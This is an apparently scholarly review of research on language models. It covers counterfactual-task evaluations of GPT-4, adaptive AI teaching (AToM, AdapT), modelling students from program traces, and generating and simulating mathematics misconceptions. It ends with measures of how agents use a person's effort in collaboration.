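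Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f<sub>w</sub> that assigns an answer to each input x under a set of assumptions w. Ordinary tests use new inputs but keep the usual w, whereas Wu and colleagues changed w. For addition, w includes the number base. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and the method is the same as in ordinary addition except that one carries at nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100, which is 81 in base 10. A model that answers 89 has added in base 10, since base 9 has no digit 9.

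A wrong answer could also mean that the model had not understood the new rule. For each task, Wu and colleagues therefore included a simpler question that depends on the same rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next; 18, for example, is followed by 20, not 19. GPT-4 got 90 per cent of these questions right, but only 39 per cent of the sums.

They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 on eleven tasks. These are GPT-4's scores on seven of them, in per cent, with an instruction to think step by step:

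| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version | Understanding of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Deciding what follows from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving the coordinates of three objects | Compass directions rotated by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
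| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Finding a note in a well-known melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

GPT-4 also did worse on the changed versions of the other tasks, which involved writing programs, finding a sentence's subject and verb, drawing, and playing chords. Its score of 53.6 per cent on chess was little better than guessing, because half of the openings were legal. On most tasks, though, it still did better than chance with the changed rule, so some of its ability transferred. All four models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones.

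Some of the changed tasks may be harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and someone who remembers a tune in C major has to transpose it to find a note in another key. But difficulty does not easily explain the differences between bases. When GPT-4 answered without reasoning step by step, it got 82 per cent of sums right in base 8 and 63 per cent in base 16, but only 23 per cent in base 9 and 38 per cent in base 11. The other three models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests that the models' accuracy depended on how often they had seen a base in training.

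GPT-4 had probably learned a method of adding that worked best with carrying at ten, rather than memorising the answers. It also got 83 per cent of four-digit sums right in base 10, and there are 81 million of those. Wu and colleagues reject a strict choice between reasoning and reciting, pointing out that models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the changed version too.

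The task with compass directions is an exception, and they compare it to inverse scaling. GPT-4 scored highest on the usual version, at 98 per cent, but fell to 9 per cent when the directions were rotated by 180 degrees. PaLM 2 scored 84 per cent on the usual version and 91 per cent on the rotated one. A stronger model may be more likely to keep following the conventions of its training text, as McKenzie and colleagues had suggested for tasks like the one with altered quotes. But the two models may also just have had different training data.

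People might also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expect that people would succeed given enough time to think and check their work. Solved examples are perhaps the nearest equivalent for a model. With 16 of them, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent, against 99.9 in base 10. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that further examples helped less and less. Still, the examples closed about four fifths of the gap, and a single worked example similarly enabled the largest PaLM to do Into the Unknown, so both models had more of the ability than their first scores indicated.

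## Teaching and modelling students

A teacher who picks examples for a student has to work out what the student believes, and those beliefs change with every example. Ross worked on this problem at MIT with Andreas. They first built an automatic teacher, then turned to modelling the mistakes students make.

### Choosing examples for an unknown student

A child who says that 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/5 has probably kept the common denominator, as in addition. One who says that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has combined the numerators and denominators separately, as in multiplication. Both mistakes are common, and a teacher would need different examples to correct them. Earlier work on Bayesian teaching generally assumed that the teacher knows what the student believes at the start. Ross and Andreas (2024) dropped this assumption in *Toward In-Context Teaching*.

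In their version, the teacher poses a problem x, the student guesses an answer ŷ, and the teacher gives the right answer y. The student belongs to some type α, which determines how plausible each possible rule h seems at first. The student then revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, where E stands for the examples so far:

$$p(h\mid E,\alpha)\propto p(h\mid\alpha)\prod_{(x,y)\in E}p(y\mid x,h)$$

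The teacher knows the right rule, h*, but not α. Ross and Andreas's method, AToM (Adaptive Teaching tOwards Misconceptions), first finds the type that best explains the student's guesses:

$$\hat\alpha=\arg\max_{\alpha}\sum_i\log p(\hat y_i\mid x_i,E_{i-1},\alpha)$$

E<sub>i−1</sub> contains only the examples that the student had seen before guess i. AToM then picks the next example, the one that would leave a student of this type most confident in the right rule:

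$$(x,y)_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{x,y}\;p(h^*\mid E,(x,y),\hat\alpha)$$

Suppose there are two equally likely types, one that adds fractions wrongly and one that only multiplies them wrongly, and the student says that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. To use invented numbers, say that the first type gives this answer with probability 0.9, and the second, who would normally say 5/6, with probability 0.1. The probability of the first type then rises from 0.5 to

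$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

AToM keeps the type that makes the guesses most probable, which here is the same one, without calculating this figure. For this student, a good next example is an addition with different denominators. An example like 1/5 + 2/5 = 3/5 would be less useful, because the student might conclude that you add the denominators only when they differ.

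The order of events also matters. A correct answer to the next addition problem is weaker evidence against the first type than it would have been at the start, because the student has just seen a correction. AToM accounts for this by comparing each guess with what a student of each type would have believed at the time. But it always picks the most likely type, even when another is almost as likely, and never poses a problem just to find out more about the student. Ross and Andreas mention that both could be improved.

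### AdapT's simulated and human students

To compare teachers, Ross and Andreas built AdapT, which consists of a set of simulated students and a chat platform for human ones. The simulated students are student models, programs that imitate how a learner with particular misconceptions would answer. They cover three domains:

| Domain | What the student has to learn | Types of student |
|---|---|---|
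| Fractions | How to add and multiply them | Wrong about addition; wrong about multiplication |
| English verbs | Which past-tense ending a verb takes, as in "fry" and "fried" | Four types, each unfamiliar with one kind of ending |
| Functions | What an invented function, "wug", does to a number | Wrong about when wug is undefined; wrong about b in the formula a·x + b |

AToM taught these students almost as efficiently as a teacher that knew their type from the start. It beat random examples and the standard Bayesian method, which guesses the type once and never revises the guess. GPT-4, with a prompt describing the possible types, did better than random examples but worse than both AToM and the standard method, even when the prompt gave the student's actual type. But the comparison favours AToM, because the students' answers were generated by the same model of the student that AToM uses,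 with the same amount of noise.

GPT-4 was also poor at diagnosis. At the end of the lesson it identified the type every time for verbs, but only 67 per cent of the time for fractions and 53 per cent for functions, where guessing would give 50. Its accuracy on functions had fallen from 64 per cent after ten examples, apparently because it gave too much weight to the student's recent answers, which by then were mostly correct.

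For the human experiment, Ross and Andreas recruited people online who had some programming experience and gave them ten minutes to work out what wug does. Each person got two hints from a "Dr. Smith", one right and one wrong, which created the two types of student. Each teacher taught 110 sessions, five for each of the 22 combinations of function and student type. People scored higher the sooner they guessed the parts of the function correctly. Scores averaged 0.205 with random examples, 0.273 with AToM and 0.279 with GPT-4.

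AToM and GPT-4 both beat random examples by about a third. Both differences were statistically significant, and the two teachers did not differ meaningfully. The gains came from people who were wrong about when wug is undefined. For those who were wrong about b, neither teacher was significantly better than random examples.

GPT-4 taught as well as AToM even though it could barely tell the types of student apart. It identified people's type 53 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for AToM. One likely reason it still taught well is that it tended to start with small inputs, from which people can easily work out a and b. AToM started with large inputs because they rule out more functions, and its model of a student doesn't account for how hard the arithmetic is. Ross and Andreas also tried passing AToM's diagnosis to GPT-4, but the combination did no better than either teacher alone.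 The platform helped GPT-4 throughout by supplying the right answer to every problem it posed.

### What edit histories add to finished programs

AdapT's student types were set by hand, and Ross and Andreas suggested learning richer ones from real data. Pencil Code, a free website where beginners use text or visual blocks to write programs that draw pictures or play music, provided a large amount of such data. For *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) collected programs written there under 1.3 million usernames between 2015 and 2024. Megha Srivastava of Stanford contributed equally with Ross, and the other authors were Jeremiah Blanchard of the University of Florida and Andreas.

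A trace records every version of a program that the student ran, and when. A finished drawing of a snowman does not show whether the student wrote the program in one go or spent half an hour moving circles around. To find out how useful this history is, Ross and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on three kinds of data: the real traces, only the final programs, and artificial traces that built up each final program by adding lines. Training also adjusted a list of 768 numbers for each student, called an embedding, to capture what was distinctive about that student.

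The model trained on real traces matched students' final programs about as closely as the model trained only on final programs, and its programs were more varied. With a larger model, OLMo-2, and equal amounts of text, training on traces produced slightly closer programs (0.284 against 0.262 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1). Both models did very badly on assignments whose titles were not in the training data, scoring 0.059 and 0.042.

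The traces helped more in predicting how students work. A simple classifier, given the model's internal state for an unfinished program, could predict better than chance how many more attempts the student would make, how long they would take, and whether they would backtrack (make an edit that takes the program further from its final form). Most of these predictions got worse when Ross and colleagues swapped in another student's embedding, so the model had learned something about individuals as well as assignments. For a new student, updating only the embedding improved the predicted programs after a single trace, and the improvement levelled off after about four traces.

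They also gave the models programs that had crashed, for example because the student had used an undefined colour, "babyblue", and let them continue. The model trained on real traces reached a program that ran in 60 to 64 per cent of cases, against 39 to 45 per cent for the one trained on artificial traces. A model trained on artificial traces that could also delete lines, which made the comparison fairer, reached only 40 or 41 per cent. Replacing the student's embedding with a strong student's made success more likely but made the result less like what the real student went on to write.

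A program that runs is not necessarily correct, and no student received help from the model, so its value for teaching is unknown. The analysis of individuals covers only students with 20 to 200 traces, while the average user has fewer than three. *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, a 2026 paper that builds on this work, notes that the traces leave out how the learning environment responded to each attempt. A student may have made an edit because of an error message that is missing from the traces.

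### MISTAKE

Traces record what students did but not why. The other 2025 paper, *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, concerns the misconceptions behind wrong answers in school mathematics. Experts' descriptions of these misconceptions are scarce and expensive, so Ross and Andreas had a language model generate descriptions instead. Their method, MISTAKE, starts from a question and its right answer, such as the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27.

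1. The model proposes three wrong answers, such as 2, 12 and 17.
2. For each one, it infers a misconception that would explain it. For 17, this might be that the range is the largest number in the list.
3. It then simulates a student who has this misconception, writing out the student's reasoning and answer.
4. MISTAKE compares the two answers. If the simulated student also says 17, the misconception probably does explain the answer, and the example gets extra weight in training. If the student gives a different wrong answer, the example stays with ordinary weight. If the student gets the question right, MISTAKE discards it.

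The student's answer of 2 in the range example shows why the comparison is useful. The model's explanation might be that the student "does not find the largest number minus the smallest". That description fits almost any wrong answer, and a simulated student with this misconception might well answer 12 instead of 2.

Ross and Andreas used the resulting examples to fine-tune two copies of the model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), one to simulate students and one to infer misconceptions. The two copies then generated new examples, and the cycle ran four times. They tested the model on questions from the learning platform Eedi, where teachers had written the wrong options and described the misconception behind many of them. In three separate tasks, it had to choose the option that a student with a given misconception would choose, infer the misconception from the option, and write wrong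 options that matched the teachers'.

| Model | Questions solved correctly | Student's answer simulated | Misconception inferred (score) | Wrong options matching teachers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 40.8% | 0.178 | 22.6% |
| The same with MISTAKE | not reported | 44.4% | 0.204 | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% | 0.259 | 42.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% | 0.271 | 44.7% |

The score for inferring misconceptions is 1 if the right one is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The paper's headline gains of 9, 15 and 64.6 per cent are relative to the starting values. In absolute terms, simulation improved by less than four percentage points, and random guessing among the three wrong options would score 33 per cent. The gain in writing wrong options is much larger. Improving these options also doesn't require fine-tuning, since applying the same check to GPT-4o's options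 raised their match from 42.7 to 49.7 per cent.

Versions of MISTAKE without the check, or with only one of the two models trained, generally improved less. But the check can only show that a misconception and an answer fit together, so a model could pass it with a mistake that no child makes. The comparison with teachers' options partly guards against this, but those options reflect the mistakes teachers expect rather than students' actual answers.

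### Do simulated students behave like real ones?

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones. They took online conversations between human tutors and middle-school students on Eedi and had models write the student's next message. When the real student had made an error, prompted models made the same error 1 to 3 per cent of the time, and models fine-tuned on real conversations did so 5 to 8 per cent of the time. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that conversation, GPT-4.1 made the same error only 19 per cent of the time.

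The models prompted to act as students were too good, mostly answering correctly, and too polite. When a tutor asked one student whether they were happy to enter their answer, the student wrote "yes", while a prompted model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Fine-tuning brought the models' style and their mix of questions, answers and small talk much closer to real students'. Nobody could predict every error, because a student might answer differently on another day, and Scarlatos and colleagues do not know how high a score is possible. But the scores are low enough to cast doubt on tutoring systems that developers have trained or tested only on simulated students.

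These models had to predict which error was coming, whereas MISTAKE's simulator is given a description of the misconception. The simulator's task is easier, and newer models are good at it. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026), working with Daniel Bauer at Columbia University, told 13 models to answer 60 questions about short Python programs as if they had a particular misconception. Claude Opus 5 gave the answer that fits the misconception 96.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95 per cent. Half of the questions were true or false, so any wrong answer to those counted as fitting the misconception. Some smaller models specialised in programming kept giving the right answer instead, and Qwen3-coder did so 53 per cent of the time. The best models can now mostly follow a stated misconception, but it is still hard to know which misconceptions a given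 student has and when they will show.

A student with a misconception still gets many questions right. Someone who thinks the range is the largest number, for example, will correctly say that the range of 0, 3 and 17 is 17. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on single errors in algebra, such as turning b(cx + d) into bcx + d. The models then made mistakes on problems where the error does not apply, unless correct solutions made up at least about a quarter of the training data. MISTAKE may have the same weakness, because it discards every example in which the simulated student is right. Ross and Andreas tested their simulator only on questions where the misconception leads to a wrong answer, so they could not have noticed the problem. But Liu and colleagues also found that models could not learn a misconception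 from final answers alone, however many they saw, which supports MISTAKE's practice of training on written reasoning.

AdapT had already given a reason to be cautious about simulated students. AToM was clearly better than GPT-4 at teaching them, but GPT-4 did just as well with people. A developer who had relied on the simulation would have underestimated GPT-4.

### How well agents use a person's effort

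Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*, apply the concern with learning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Ross is one of the 14 authors. In one scenario, a student gets step-by-step answers from a model, finishes the homework and then does badly in the next test. The model did what the student asked without giving the student what they needed, and a similar concern is behind *Into the Unknown*.

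To measure how much a person's involvement adds, the October 2025 preprint, *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, divides the work into rounds, each ending when the agent hands back to the person, and gives the result after round k a score U<sub>k</sub>. One measure, refinement gain, is how far the best version exceeds the first draft, which appears in round k′, averaged over N tasks:

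$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\max_k U_k^{(i)}-U_{k'_i}^{(i)}\right)$$

Another measure, usability drop, compares the final result with the result an impatient user would get by giving up after a set number of rounds without progress. A large drop means that the agent eventually succeeds, but the user may give up before it does.

The experiment used travel planning, with GPT-4o playing a traveller whose preferences the agent had to discover. Scores combined common sense and the traveller's requirements, and stopped improving after about five rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.617 working alone, 0.643 with its first draft in collaboration and 0.680 at its best. GPT-4o scored 0.518 alone but only 0.507 at its best in collaboration, partly because it got stuck repeating the same actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.572 alone to 0.450 in collaboration, but rose to 0.687 when it had to decide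 at each step whether to involve the traveller. With that extra step, an impatient user would have lost 31 to 39 per cent of the final score across the four models tested, compared with 18 to 30 per cent without it.

Shen and colleagues write in their discussion that collaboration consistently beats working alone, but this isn't true of their results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Refinement gain also overstates how much the agents improve, because it uses the best version from any round. It can never be negative, even when later changes make the plan worse. GPT-4o's gain was 0.024, although its final plans scored slightly lower than its first drafts (0.479 against 0.483).

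The traveller was simulated too, and real people may be less patient or less clear about what they want. The experiment also measured effort by the number of rounds and judged only the plan. It did not measure whether the person understood more by the end, which was the point of the homework example.
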